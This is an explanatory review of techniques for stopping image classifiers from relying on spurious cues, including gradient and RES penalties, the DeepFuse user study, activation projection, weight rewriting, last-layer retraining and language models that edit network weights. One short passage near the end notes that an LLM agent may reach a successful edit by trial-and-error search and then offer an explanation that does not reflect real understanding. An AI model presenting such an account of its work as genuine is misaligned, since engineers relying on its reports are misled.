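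A cue can influence a network's response even when the gradient is small. Suppose the response to a ball is 0 when the ball's contrast is below 0.4 and 1 when it is above 0.6, and rises steeply in between. The response is flat around both a picture without a ball (contrast 0) and a picture with a clear one (contrast 1), so the gradient and the penalty are zero for both. Yet removing the ball from the second picture changes the response from 1 to 0, which an occlusion test would detect. Ross and colleagues describe their gradients as first-order approximations, and such approximations fail in this situation.

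Marks also cover regions of an image, so an engineer can mark the cactus beside a woodpecker, but she can't mark the red of a male pine grosbeak without also marking the bird. Negative links are difficult too. If a network treats the absence of a cat as evidence for a tie, the photographs where this happens contain no cat to mark. Plumb and colleagues compared SPIRE with five older methods, including the gradient penalty, and only one of the five helped at all with negative links, perhaps partly for this reason.

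### Coarser maps and rougher outlines

Later methods keep the structure of this loss but change which explanation it penalises or how it treats the marks. One variant penalises the Grad-CAM map instead of the gradient at each pixel. This suits marks that cover whole objects, but the map is coarse, so if one cell contains both the ball and the dog's paw, the penalty cannot apply to one without the other.

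People seldom draw exact outlines. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *RES*, list three problems with using their marks directly. The boundary may be slightly wrong. The marks may be incomplete, because people tend to stop once they have marked enough to justify the answer. Finally, people mark a region as either relevant or irrelevant, while a saliency map has many intermediate values.

For each image, let $F$ be 1 where the person marked a relevant region, $C$ be 1 where they marked an irrelevant one, and $H=F-C$. The map is $M$, and $\hat M$ is the same map reduced to 1 where it is above a threshold and −1 elsewhere. The explanation loss is

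$$\max\left\{0,\ \left\lVert(\hat M-H)\cdot\mathbf 1(H\neq0)\right\rVert-\alpha\right\}+d\left(M\cdot\mathbf 1(H\neq0),\ h(F,C)\cdot\mathbf 1(H\neq0)\right)$$

The factor $\mathbf 1(H\neq0)$ is 1 in marked regions and 0 elsewhere, so the loss does not penalize the network for using a region that the person overlooked. The allowance $\alpha$ sets how much disagreement goes unpenalized. The function $h$ softens the marks near their edges, and training adjusts how it does so. The distance $d$ measures the difference between the softened marks and the original map.

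For example, in a row of five cells, the engineer marks the first two as dog and the last as ball and leaves the others blank, so $H$ is 1, 1, 0, 0, −1. The map's values are 0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, so with a threshold of 0.5, $\hat M$ is 1, −1, 1, −1, −1. Among the marked cells, only the second disagrees, by 2. If the norm adds up absolute differences and $\alpha$ is 1, the first part of the loss is 1. The map also highlights the third cell, but that cell adds nothing to the loss because the engineer left it blank. If it contains the dog's tail, the network should be free to use it, but if it contains a second ball, RES leaves the mistake uncorrected.

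Gao and colleagues report that RES improved the explanations and accuracy of networks for scene recognition and gender classification. Sun and colleagues, who use RES in DeepFuse, say it outperformed two earlier methods in benchmark tests. One of those methods, HAICS, learns from rough scribbles, according to *DUE* (2024). Several people worked on both RES and DeepFuse, so an independent comparison would be useful.

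### Six methods on the same images

Researchers seldom compare these methods with one another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, finds that they often develop them in isolation, under different names and assumptions. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, are an exception. They ran six methods on Decoy MNIST, on a version with pictures of clothing (Decoy Fashion-MNIST), and on photographs of skin lesions, some of which show a coloured patch beside the lesion. The table gives accuracy on test images:

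| Method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Gradient penalty, from Ross and colleagues | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP, a penalty on another kind of explanation | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT, a reward for using marked regions | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
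| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

Without grey squares, the networks reached 98.8% on digits and 89.1% on clothing, so the gradient penalty fully restored accuracy. HINT did not help with clothing. It rewards the network for using the right region but does not penalize it for using the wrong one, so a network can use both.

Friedrich and colleagues then tested the methods with arbitrary marks, which contain no useful information. A sound method should leave accuracy roughly unchanged in this test. The gradient penalty did, changing accuracy by 3.3 points on digits and 1.4 on clothing. CDEP raised accuracy on digits by 17.8 points with arbitrary marks and 18.2 with correct ones, so almost none of its improvement came from what people marked. The influence-function penalty lowered accuracy by 22 points on digits and 37 on clothing.

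When the marks covered only part of the square, the gradient penalty kept most of its benefit, but the Grad-CAM penalty's gain on digits fell from 18.5 points to 9.5. The gain from counterexamples on clothing fell from 29.4 points to 3.4, because the edited copies still showed the rest of the square. The paper therefore overstates the results when it describes incomplete marks as nearly as good as correct ones for all the methods.

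The gradient penalty also needed considerably fewer marked images than counterexamples did, overcoming the grey squares with only a few dozen. In one of their own experiments, on tiny coloured images, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the collection, to make a network switch from one rule to another. They reduced this to 50 by including marked images in every small batch the network trained on, which adds no work for the annotator.

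Judging by these results, the gradient penalty is the best starting point for a cue that occupies its own region of the image. But a grey square in a corner is about the easiest cue to mark, and many of these comparisons used tiny images. For photographs, the amount of labelling work depends on which annotations already exist. SPIRE needs object outlines, which COCO had and most company datasets lack, although Plumb and colleagues had some success with rough outlines from a simple program. Reweighting needs one label per cue for every training image, though each label is quicker to provide than an outline.

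### Better maps without better behaviour

The skin lesion results show why a heatmap is a poor test of a correction. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly three kinds of heatmap highlighted the coloured patches. Training with the Grad-CAM penalty did not change accuracy, but it cut the score on Grad-CAM maps from 35.2% to 0.9%. The score on maps from LIME, which covers parts of the image and fits a simple model to the results, fell only from 63.6% to 34.7%. The Grad-CAM maps were bound to improve most because the training had optimised them.

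The grey squares in the clothing test images had random shades, so accuracy directly measures how much a network relies on them. HINT lowered the Grad-CAM score for the square from 34.8% to 27.8%, but accuracy stayed at 58%. CDEP raised the score to 39.1%, yet accuracy rose by 18 points. An engineer who had looked only at the Grad-CAM maps would have picked the HINT network, which relied more on the square.

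Accuracy is less informative for the skin lesions. Friedrich and colleagues treat the lower scores as evidence that the correction worked, even though accuracy did not change. They may be right, because a network can stop using the patches without becoming more accurate if the patches are as helpful in the test images as they were in training. SPIRE's results for skin lesions fit this explanation, since average precision hardly changed on the original mix but rose by 5.4 points on the balanced one. The network may also have switched to a different cue. After the gradient penalty, the heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a cue the researchers had not suspected. They could have checked by pasting patches onto some images of malignant lesions, darkening the corners of others, and counting how many of the network's answers changed.

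After any correction, an engineer can make a similar check by comparing the network's accuracy across unedited photographs of all four combinations of object and cue, kept out of training. Plumb and colleagues searched the Web for extra photographs until each combination had at least 30. That is enough to notice a difference as large as the one for tennis rackets. But with 30 images and an accuracy of 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 67%, so a test this small can confirm only a large change in the network's behaviour.

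## Do engineers build better networks when diagnosis and retraining share one tool?

An engineer who wants to act on a suspicious heatmap usually needs separate programs to lay out the heatmaps, outline objects and retrain the network. Sun and colleagues interviewed five practitioners and then built DeepFuse, a prototype that combines these steps. All 12 people who tried it ended up with a more accurate network. But most of the improvement did not depend on their corrections, and the test images could not show whether the networks had stopped relying on the cue the researchers had planted.

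### From a heatmap to a retrained network

The engineer with the dog detector would use DeepFuse as follows:

1. She uploads her network, a validation set for diagnosis and a test set for the final comparison.
2. DeepFuse makes a Grad-CAM map for each validation image, and an object detector identifies what the map covers. The engineer sees a list of object types, such as dogs and balls, with the most frequent first. She selects "dog" as the relevant one.
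3. Images with a reasonable map, judged by that choice, get a green border and the others a yellow one. Incorrect answers are on the left and correct ones on the right. She can overrule the colour of one image or a whole group with a click.
4. For each unreasonable map, DeepFuse displays an outline of the dog, also from the detector. She accepts it or draws her own.
5. The outlines go into fine-tuning with a version of the RES loss, which penalises both wrong labels and differences between the heatmap and her marks.
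6. She compares accuracy and heatmaps before and after, and also with a network that was fine-tuned without her outlines.

In the interviews, engineers complained that they could not tell whether a suspicious map was part of a pattern. The second step addresses this by showing related maps together, so if 60 maps highlight a ball, the engineer sees all 60 at once.

However, the detector recognises only the 80 object types in COCO. These include dogs and sports balls but not hospital tags or watermarks, so tags and watermarks would never appear in the list. A map that covered only a hospital tag would still look suspicious because it would contain no relevant object, but one that covered both a person and a tag might seem reasonable because the detector would recognise only the person.

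### Sorting answers by their reasons

The final comparison uses a four-way table from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, "attention" means the region that a heatmap highlights. It counts as reasonable if the region contains enough detail for a person to name the class and nothing unrelated to it. The table sorts images by whether the attention is reasonable and whether the network's answer is correct.

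Their own experiment shows how to read the table. They trained a ResNet50 to label 5,000 COCO photographs as showing a man or a woman, without planting any cue. An annotator then outlined the right region in 295 validation photographs that had a wrong answer or an unreasonable map. The researchers fine-tuned one network with these outlines, using a method called GRADIA, and another without them. These are the counts for 750 test photographs:

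| | Reasonable attention | Unreasonable attention |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, without outlines | 306 | 310 |
| Correct answer, with outlines | 518 | 104 |
| Wrong answer, without outlines | 33 | 101 |
| Wrong answer, with outlines | 94 | 34 |

The 310 photographs at the top right are implicit failures, which count as successes in an ordinary confusion matrix. With the outlines, their number fell by two-thirds, and the share of photographs with reasonable attention rose from 45.2% to 81.6%. But the network gave only six more correct answers, and the rise in accuracy from 82.1% to 82.9% was not significant.

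Wrong answers with reasonable attention almost tripled. Gao and colleagues noticed that the new maps were often smaller, sometimes too small to contain anything recognisable, and suspect that this caused some of the errors.

An engineer who looks only at wrong answers can still get much of the improvement in the attention maps. When the researchers used only the 119 outlines for photographs the network got wrong, the share of photographs with reasonable attention rose to 72.4%.

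People judged every map in this experiment, whereas DeepFuse uses the object detector to judge maps and offers three settings. The strict setting accepts a map only if it covers nothing but relevant objects, the moderate setting if most of what it covers is relevant, and the relaxed setting if it overlaps any relevant object. The share of a network's maps that count as showing reasonable attention can therefore vary greatly with the setting. Sun and colleagues do not state which setting they used for their results.

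### Twelve people and a green star

For their second study, Sun and colleagues recruited 12 people, half academic researchers and half from industry. The abstract calls them experienced CNN engineers, but three described themselves as intermediate and one as a beginner.

The task was again to label COCO photographs as showing a man or a woman, a binary that the researchers acknowledge does not represent the diversity of gender. They used 1,000 photographs for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing, each set half men and half women. They pasted a green star into the top left corner of a third of the training photographs of men. In the validation and test sets, they pasted it onto every photograph of a woman and no photograph of a man.

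The initial network, a ResNet-18, correctly classified 74% of photographs without stars. On the validation set with stars, its accuracy fell to 43.8% and it mislabelled 77.6% of the women, so it had learned to treat the star as a sign of a man.

On the first day, the participants learned to use DeepFuse, checked the heatmaps for the validation set and corrected the outlines. The researchers fine-tuned the networks overnight, and the participants examined the results on the second day. The figures for attention-guided fine-tuning are averages over the participants' 12 networks:

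| Network | Accuracy | Overlap with the person | Reasonable attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 47.6% | 0.12 | 51.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.0% | 0.26 | 79.4% |
| Attention-guided fine-tuning | 82.95% | 0.39 | 89.55% |

The overlap is the area that the highlighted region and the person share, divided by the total area they cover together. If the person fills 40 cells of a grid, and the map highlights 30 cells, 20 of them on the person, the overlap is 20/50, or 0.4. A low overlap is not always a fault, because a map that highlighted only the face, say 4 of the 40 cells, would score 0.1 even though all of it was on the person.

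A higher overlap can also come with worse maps. In another test by Gao and colleagues, outlines raised the overlap from 0.19 to 0.29 for a network that produces attention maps in a separate branch. But the share of maps that people found reasonable fell from 22.9% to 5.9%, because the maps had spread to cover both the person and the surroundings.

The participants liked DeepFuse. On a scale of 1 to 7, they gave an average of 6.42 to the statement that adjusting heatmaps can be effective in building future models, and 6.08 to DeepFuse's ability to improve a network's performance. The average was lower, 5.5, when they compared that ability with their current practice, and two considered DeepFuse less effective than their own methods. All 12 recognised the effect of the star.

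These ratings are weak evidence that the corrections worked. Participants gave most of them after DeepFuse had shown them a large rise in accuracy, and they compared the tool with their usual methods from memory, without trying those methods on the same network.

### Where the 35 points came from

Accuracy rose by 35.35 points from the initial network to the attention-guided ones. Ordinary fine-tuning, which used no outlines, accounts for 31.4 of those points, so the outlines can account for about 4 points, or 11% of the gain.

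Ordinary fine-tuning helped a surprising amount. An accuracy of 79% on the 500 test photographs means 395 correct answers. Even if the network labelled all 250 men correctly, it must also have been right about at least 145 of the 250 women (58%), all of whom had a star. The initial network was right about only 22% of the women in the validation set. More training on the original images would be unlikely to produce this change, because a star in those images always meant a man.

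The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning included the validation photographs, in which a star always meant a woman. Sun and colleagues report that the attention-guided networks used the participants' marks on those photographs, but they do not say which images they used for ordinary fine-tuning. A similar procedure is plausible here because GRADIA's loss includes the labels of the marked validation images as well as the marks.

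What the networks learned depends on how the researchers combined the images. If they fine-tuned on the training and validation sets together, 250 of the 417 photographs with a star showed a woman. That is close to balanced, so a network could have learned to give the star little weight. If they used only the validation photographs, the star identified every woman, and a network could raise its accuracy most easily by reversing the old rule.

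The test set could not distinguish a network that ignores the star from one that has reversed the rule, because its stars followed the same pattern as those in the validation set. The table shows the accuracy of three invented networks on photographs of equal numbers of men and women:

| What the network does | Stars on women only, as in the study | Stars on men only | No stars |
|---|---|---|---|
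| Answers "man" if there is a star and "woman" if not | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Answers "woman" if there is a star and "man" if not | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Ignores the star and is right about the person 74% of the time | 74% | 74% | 74% |

A network that had reversed the rule would score highly on the study's test. Sun and colleagues do not report the networks' accuracy on photographs without stars after fine-tuning, which would have helped show whether this happened.

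The heatmaps are some evidence against a complete reversal. The men in the test set had no stars, so even if all 250 of their maps were reasonable, at least 79% of the women's maps must have been reasonable. But the RES loss trains the network to produce better Grad-CAM maps, and Friedrich and colleagues found that such maps can improve much more than maps from another method.

However, the DeepFuse networks' high accuracy raises the suspicion that the star still helped them. They had at most 1,500 photographs, counting the validation set, and still reached 83%. In the GRADIA experiment, the network without planted cues had 3,500 training photographs and reached about 82%. The two experiments used different photographs and networks, so the comparison does not confirm the suspicion.

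### One baseline, counted twelve times

Sun and colleagues report that the attention-guided networks were significantly more accurate than baseline networks fine-tuned in the ordinary way ($p<0.00001$). They used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares every network in one group with every network in the other. Each group had 12 networks, and the baseline network was not more accurate in any of the 144 pairs.

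However, the paper seems to have used only one baseline network. According to a caption, only the attention-guided results are averages over 12 networks, so the test apparently counts the same baseline 12 times. If guided and baseline networks were equally good, 12 separately trained baselines would all score below all 12 guided networks by chance only once in about 2.7 million tries. A single baseline would score below all 12 once in 13 tries, or 7.7% of the time.

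The outlines may well still have helped. When Gao et al. (2022) introduced the RES loss, they trained every network five times on a similar task with men and women. Accuracy averaged 68.35% without outlines and 71.33% with them, and the standard deviation between runs was 1 point or less. If DeepFuse's baseline varied about as much, a 4-point difference would be too large to attribute to an unlucky run.

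Those networks had only 100 training photographs, however. With 3,500, GRADIA's gain was less than 1 point. Gao and colleagues also tried GRADIA with very small training sets and found that it helped most with one photograph per class and least with 50. Outlines may therefore help more when an engineer has few images, at least when no strong cue misleads the network.

### A cleaner test

Because the star is pasted on, researchers could test every photograph with and without it and count how many answers change.

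To test what the outlines contribute, the researchers would also have to make sure the fine-tuning images couldn't correct the fault by themselves. They could leave stars on a third of the men in these images and on none of the women, so that the old rule still helped predict the labels. They would then fine-tune both guided and ordinary networks on the same images, in several runs with different random starting points. If only the guided networks stopped using the star, the outlines would be the reason.

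Another useful comparison would be a network fine-tuned without an engineer, using only the outlines that DeepFuse's detector suggests, with "person" as the relevant object. It might do just as well, because participants probably accepted most of the detector's suggestions. They used the tool for an average of only 25 minutes on the first day, or about three seconds per validation photograph.

A comparison group using ordinary tools would show whether combining diagnosis and retraining in one program saves work. An engineer who has noticed the star can balance the cue without drawing any outlines, by pasting the star onto 167 of the 500 training photographs of women and retraining. DeepFuse's main advantage here might be that it helps her notice the star, but the study can't measure that because nobody searched for the star without DeepFuse.

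### What the participants objected to

Half of the participants worried that people would disagree about the right outline. One pointed out that engineers just starting to explore a network may not yet have criteria for good and bad attention. Sun and colleagues reply that a future version should give users firmer guidelines, especially for tasks that need expertise, such as diagnosing tuberculosis from chest X-rays.

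Guidelines can help annotators agree on easy tasks. Gao and colleagues gave three annotators a 15-minute video and a short quiz before they judged whether maps were reasonable. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.75 and 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But people who follow the same guideline can agree on an outline that leaves out useful evidence, and retraining on their marks would then push the network away from that evidence.

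Five participants doubted that the method would work for larger collections. At three seconds per image, a million images would take more than 800 hours. Sun and colleagues agree that this is a serious limit and suggest that nobody should have to review more than a few thousand images or work for more than an hour. They propose grouping the images by content and showing a sample from each group, or letting a program choose the images whose labels would help the network most. They have not tested either idea in DeepFuse. Sampling would make it easier to miss a rare cue, such as the hospital tag that appears in 2% of images.

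The wait for retraining was also a problem, because fine-tuning took at least a few hours and an administrator had to run the jobs from a queue. Two participants wanted to see the effect of each correction immediately. The paper suggests that future systems could update the network while the user is still marking images. This would let an engineer try out an outline she is unsure about. But if the validation images contained the same misleading cue as the test images, a bad correction would also quickly appear to help.

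Some complaints were about drawing. Participants found it hard to trace curves and to mark areas near the edge of an image, and one objected that a region could only be inside or outside the outline. Sun and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the centre of a marked area. That might work for a dog in the middle of an outline, but not for a skin lesion whose ragged border is the important sign.

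### Correction tools for other models

The largest recent study of people improving a model with explanations used patient measurements rather than images. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked healthcare workers to improve a model that predicted diabetes from eight measurements per patient. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Participants could remove measurements, restrict the range of patients or let the system correct problems such as outliers, and then retrain the model.

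The 70 people in the main analysis each used one of three dashboards. One described the training data, another described the model's rules and most important measurements, and the third combined both. Participants had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible. Those with the combined dashboard achieved significantly higher accuracy than either other group, and 16 of 18 improved on the original model. They also found the task more demanding.

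They did not understand the model any better, according to a questionnaire that tested their mental models. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly. In separate interviews, one person who had seen only the explanations of the model said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher." A tool can evidently help people find a better setting without closing the gap between how they expect the model to work and how it works.

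The accuracy results also have weaknesses. Participants could try many settings and keep the one with the highest accuracy on the test data, so a high score could reflect luck as well as good choices. The study had no comparison group without explanations. It also excluded 22 people who had not finished the tasks or the questionnaire, which left 18 people in the combined group and 25 and 27 in the other two. If the groups started out equal, the combined group, which had the most demanding dashboard, lost the most participants, and those who remained may have been the most capable or patient.

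Users can also find a system easy to correct without making its output significantly more correct. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) tested a system that learns physical activities from demonstrations and writes programs for them. Of its 20 users, 18 found it easy to correct what the system had learned. Most users made a single round of corrections. After all the users' corrections, the programs were 16.7% more complete on average. Correctness rose by 6.9%, but that gain was not significant.

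Some studies of tools for neural networks are too small or too unlike ordinary work to show whether engineers build better networks. Four experts tried *iNNspector*, and two of them had helped define its requirements. They inspected networks that the researchers had prepared to imitate successive rounds of improvement, so the study tested whether the tool was useful for inspection, not whether the experts' own changes would work.

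In *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (2025), users guide training by rearranging points on a plot of the network's internal representation, where each point is one example. The user study's questionnaire included a question about whether the system biased participants. DeepFuse's survey had no such question, although its users began with outlines and coloured borders that the program had already chosen.

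Those starting suggestions matter even when a tool only explains a model. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), 24 people used interactive explanations for a bird identification task. Interaction gave them more control and helped them find relevant information quickly, but it also created new difficulties. The paper recommends choosing the default view carefully and limiting the range of outputs users can produce.

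Combining correction with training doesn't always save time. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of tools for outlining objects, distinguishes corrections that improve the outline in one image from those that change the model. With Segment Anything, a pretrained model, a user can improve an outline by adding clicks while the weights stay the same. The review cites a timed study of surgical videos in which outlining was faster with help from SAM2, a model of this kind, than with repeated retraining on the user's corrections. An engineer who needs outlines for a large collection of images may therefore save time by producing them with a pretrained model and then retraining her own network once.

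## Can a network be corrected after training by editing its weights or activations?

Some DeepFuse participants wanted to see the effect of a correction immediately, without waiting for fine-tuning. An engineer can shorten the wait by leaving most of the trained network unchanged. She can remove an unwanted signal as it passes through one layer, change that layer's weights with a formula, or retrain only the last layer. Since November 2026, researchers have also let language models choose and write such edits. All of these methods are quick, but they can help only if the network already encodes the information it should use.

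### Projecting out an unwanted direction

At each layer, the network represents an image as a list of numbers, its activation. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduces a method, P-ClArC, that corrects this list. Suppose the engineer has found that her network relies on a tag in the corner of some photographs. She then does the following:

1. She chooses a layer and collects its activations for images with the tag and images without it.
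2. She trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups, as in TCAV. Its weights, scaled to a length of 1, give the tag's direction $v$.
3. She calculates $z$, the average activation of the images without the tag.
4. She adds a step after the layer that replaces every activation $x$ with

$$h(x)=(I-vv^\top)x+vv^\top z$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The first term removes the activation's component along $v$, and the second adds the average component along $v$ for clean images, those without a tag. For example, if the activation is (3, 4), the unwanted direction is (0, 1) and the clean average along that direction is 1, then the first term is (3, 0), the second is (0, 1), and the result is (3, 1).

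If the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the engineer can get the same result by editing its weights instead of the activation. With weights $w=(2,1)$, the original activation (3, 4) gives a score of 10 and the corrected one gives 7. She could also get 7 from the original activation by changing the weights to (2, 0) and adding a constant of 1.

A second method in the paper, A-ClArC, keeps the direction but makes it less useful for predicting the class. It adds the tag's signal to the activations of randomly chosen images from all classes while the layers above continue training. If images with the tag have an average of 4 along $v$, an activation of (3, 1) becomes (3, 4) whether the image shows a dog or a car. This takes longer than P-ClArC, which needs no training beyond the linear classifier. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* applies both methods to datasets that include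 ImageNet and photographs of skin lesions, and reports that they significantly reduced networks' reliance on such features.

### What a projection can throw away

P-ClArC assumes that the network represents everything else in directions at right angles to $v$, which the paper calls a strong assumption. If it holds, clean images hardly vary along $v$, so the projection leaves them almost unchanged.

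Suppose it doesn't hold, and the network measures evidence for "dog" along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A clear photograph of a dog without any tag might have the activation (3, 4), which contains 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 units of that evidence. Projecting it to (3, 1) leaves only 2.6 units. The projection also maps two clean images with activations (3, 0) and (3, 2) to the same point, (3, 1), so no later layer can tell them apart.

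This overlap is likely when the unwanted feature nearly always appears with one class. In the bird study, every training photograph with a cactus showed a gila woodpecker. A linear classifier trained to detect the cactus could partly learn to detect the woodpecker, and projecting out the classifier's direction would then also remove some information about the bird. The engineer can reduce this risk by comparing photographs of the same species with and without a cactus, or by comparing photographs with copies in which the cactus has been erased.

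She can also test the assumption by measuring how much clean images vary along $v$ and checking whether the projection lowers accuracy on them. If it does, she could apply the projection only to images in which a separate detector finds the tag. Clean photographs would then keep all their evidence, but a photograph of a dog with a tag would still lose some.

Removing a single direction may also not be enough. The skin-cancer network that Dreyer and colleagues audited was still sensitive to a reddish tint after they disabled 40 neurons.

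### Rewriting one rule at one layer

Sometimes the engineer wants the network to treat one thing as it already treats another. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that uses wheels to recognise cars and fails when the wheels are wooden. The engineer could fine-tune it on pictures of cars with wooden wheels, but it might still not recognise a truck or a scooter with such wheels. Santurkar and colleagues wanted to change how the network treats wooden wheels on any vehicle.

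Their method needs one photograph of a car, with the wheel marked, and a copy in which the wheel is wooden. At the chosen layer, the input that comes from the wheel's location is the *key*, and the layer's response to it is the *value*. The edit changes the weights so that the key for a wooden wheel produces the value for an ordinary one. For a single key $k$ and a desired response $r$, the smallest change to the weights $W$ that does this is

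$$W'=W+\frac{(r-Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Suppose the layer has two inputs and one output, which measures how wheel-like something is, with weights (1, 0). An ordinary wheel has the key (2, 0) and gets a response of 2. A wooden wheel has the key (1, 2) and gets a response of 1, which is 1 too low. Since $k^\top k$ is 5, the new weights are (1, 0) + (1, 2)/5 = (1.2, 0.4). The wooden wheel now gets 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, as intended.

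But the edit also affects other keys. The response to the ordinary wheel rises to 2.4, and a wooden table with the key (0, 2) now produces a weak wheel response of 0.8, up from 0. Real layers have far more inputs, so unrelated keys can more easily be nearly at right angles. An engineer should still test the edited network on other wooden objects.

Synced's *MIT Open-Sources a Toolkit for Editing Classifiers* (2021) summarises two tests. In one, the edit significantly reduced a network's errors on vehicles in snow. In the other, it corrected all the errors caused by typographic attacks, in which written words on an object lead the network to misclassify it. In both cases, the researchers knew which feature caused the errors and what the network should have detected instead. For the dog detector, an engineer might map the ball to the grass around it. The right replacement is less obvious for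 a hospital's scanner properties, which affect the whole image.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose deep feature reweighting, which freezes the whole network except its last layer and retrains that layer on a small set of images in which the spurious feature does not help predict the label. They argue that ordinary training already teaches a network the intended features well enough, so only the weights of those features in the final decision need to change.

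Let $f(x)$ be the features that reach the last layer, and let the images fall into four groups: dog and ball, dog only, ball only, and neither. Training then looks for the weights $W$ and constants $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}-\ln p_{y_i}\big(Wf(x_i)+b\big)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$ and $p_{y_i}$ the probability of the correct label. Each group counts equally. Since $f$ stays fixed, the engineer can calculate the features of each image once and reuse them, which makes this much faster than training the whole network.

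Whether retraining only the last layer works depends on which features the frozen layers provide. Let *animal* be +1 if the image contains a dog and −1 if not, and let *ball* be +1 if it contains a ball and −1 if not. Suppose one feature is *animal + 2 × ball* and another is *ball*. Neither measures *animal* alone, but the last layer can recover *animal* exactly by subtracting twice the second feature from the first. The feature that detects the ball therefore lets the network remove the ball's effect on its prediction.

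Without the second feature, the four groups have the values 3 (dog and ball), 1 (ball only), −1 (dog only) and −3 (neither). No cut-off separates the two dog groups from the other two, so the last layer will always get at least one group wrong.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested final-layer retraining on realistic medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy in the group where the network does worst, but that the network remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Plumb and colleagues also retrained only the final layer in their COCO experiment, and most of the network's reliance on the second object remained.

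### Language models that write the edit

In the methods so far, a person decides what to change and a formula or training procedure calculates the new weights. In *weight-space programming*, a general-purpose language model does both. It reads another network's weights and writes new ones from a description in words, without gradient descent. *WeightBench* (2026) distinguishes this from fixed editing algorithms because the language model decides what to analyse and how to modify the network.

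Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab introduced the term on 2 November 2026 in a blog post from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. One of their examples was a failing network that controlled a simulated car. GPT-6 Astra repaired it in a single reply by changing 3.5% of the network's weights (*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, 2026).

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, often repeated itself until it ran out of space. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, 85 of the model's first 96 answers reached the length limit. Astra found a direction that two layers were writing repeatedly and weakened it by editing 131,072 weights, 0.016% of the total. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. When the researchers tried the approach on Gemma 3 270M, which seldom repeated itself, the score rose only from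 6.8% to 7.7%. They concluded that editing can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has, but may not be able to create a new one.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that a successful edit may come from search rather than understanding. An agent that can run the network may try changes until the score improves. That may be good enough for an engineer who only wants a repair, but it gives her a reason to be cautious about the agent's explanation of what was wrong.

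### Changing a classifier on request

In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) tested how well language models edit image classifiers. A request might be to move one bird species to another class, to stop the network from confusing two classes, or to correct its answers for sketches of one class. Each request comes with five or eight images with the labels they should have after the edit, and 64 others for which the network's answers should not change. The language model sees only the network's responses to the images, not the images themselves, and can make at most eight edits.

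The agents could change any layer, but they nearly always chose the last. GPT-6 Astra edited its weights in 291 of 292 sessions and Claude Opus 5.5 in 296 of 308. The typical edit by Opus picks a direction $d$ in which the images in question differ from the others, adds it to the weights of the new class $t$ and subtracts it from those of the old class $y$:

$$w_t'=w_t+\beta d,\qquad w_y'=w_y-\beta d$$

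Suppose the old class has weights (1, 1), the new class has weights (2, 0), and the image we want to move to the new class has features (3, 4). The old class scores 7 and the new class scores 6. After an edit with $d=(0,1)$ and $\beta=0.25$, the old class scores 6 and the new class scores 7, so the image switches. But the edit also switches another image of the old class, with features (2, 3). Its old-class score falls from 5 to 4.25, while its new-class score rises from 4 to 4.75.

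To account for such side effects, Ropinski and Kranz subtracted the share of other images that the edit disturbed from the share of target images that it corrected or moved. If an edit moves 80% of the target images and disturbs 10% of the others, the net score is 0.70. These are the averages over nine combinations of dataset, task and network:

| How the researchers trained the classifier | Edits by GPT-6 Astra | Edits by Claude Opus 5.5 |
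|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Label smoothing, which makes answers less extreme | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Rehearsing edits by gradient steps | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Rehearsing edits like those the agents make | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The last row is Ropinski and Kranz's own method. During training, it repeatedly makes a temporary edit to the last layer and penalises the network if the edit fails on new images or changes other answers. It did significantly better than standard training for both agents, but its advantage over rehearsed gradient steps was not significant. An engineer also has to use it before she knows which edits she will need.

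With every training method, accuracy on the full test set ended 3 to 4 points below that of the unedited network. The first edit in a session lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and later edits recovered a substantial part of the loss. The final loss is large for such a small change. In CIFAR-100, for example, each of the 100 original classes makes up 1% of the test images, so a loss of 3 points would affect three times as many images as the class the engineer wanted to move.

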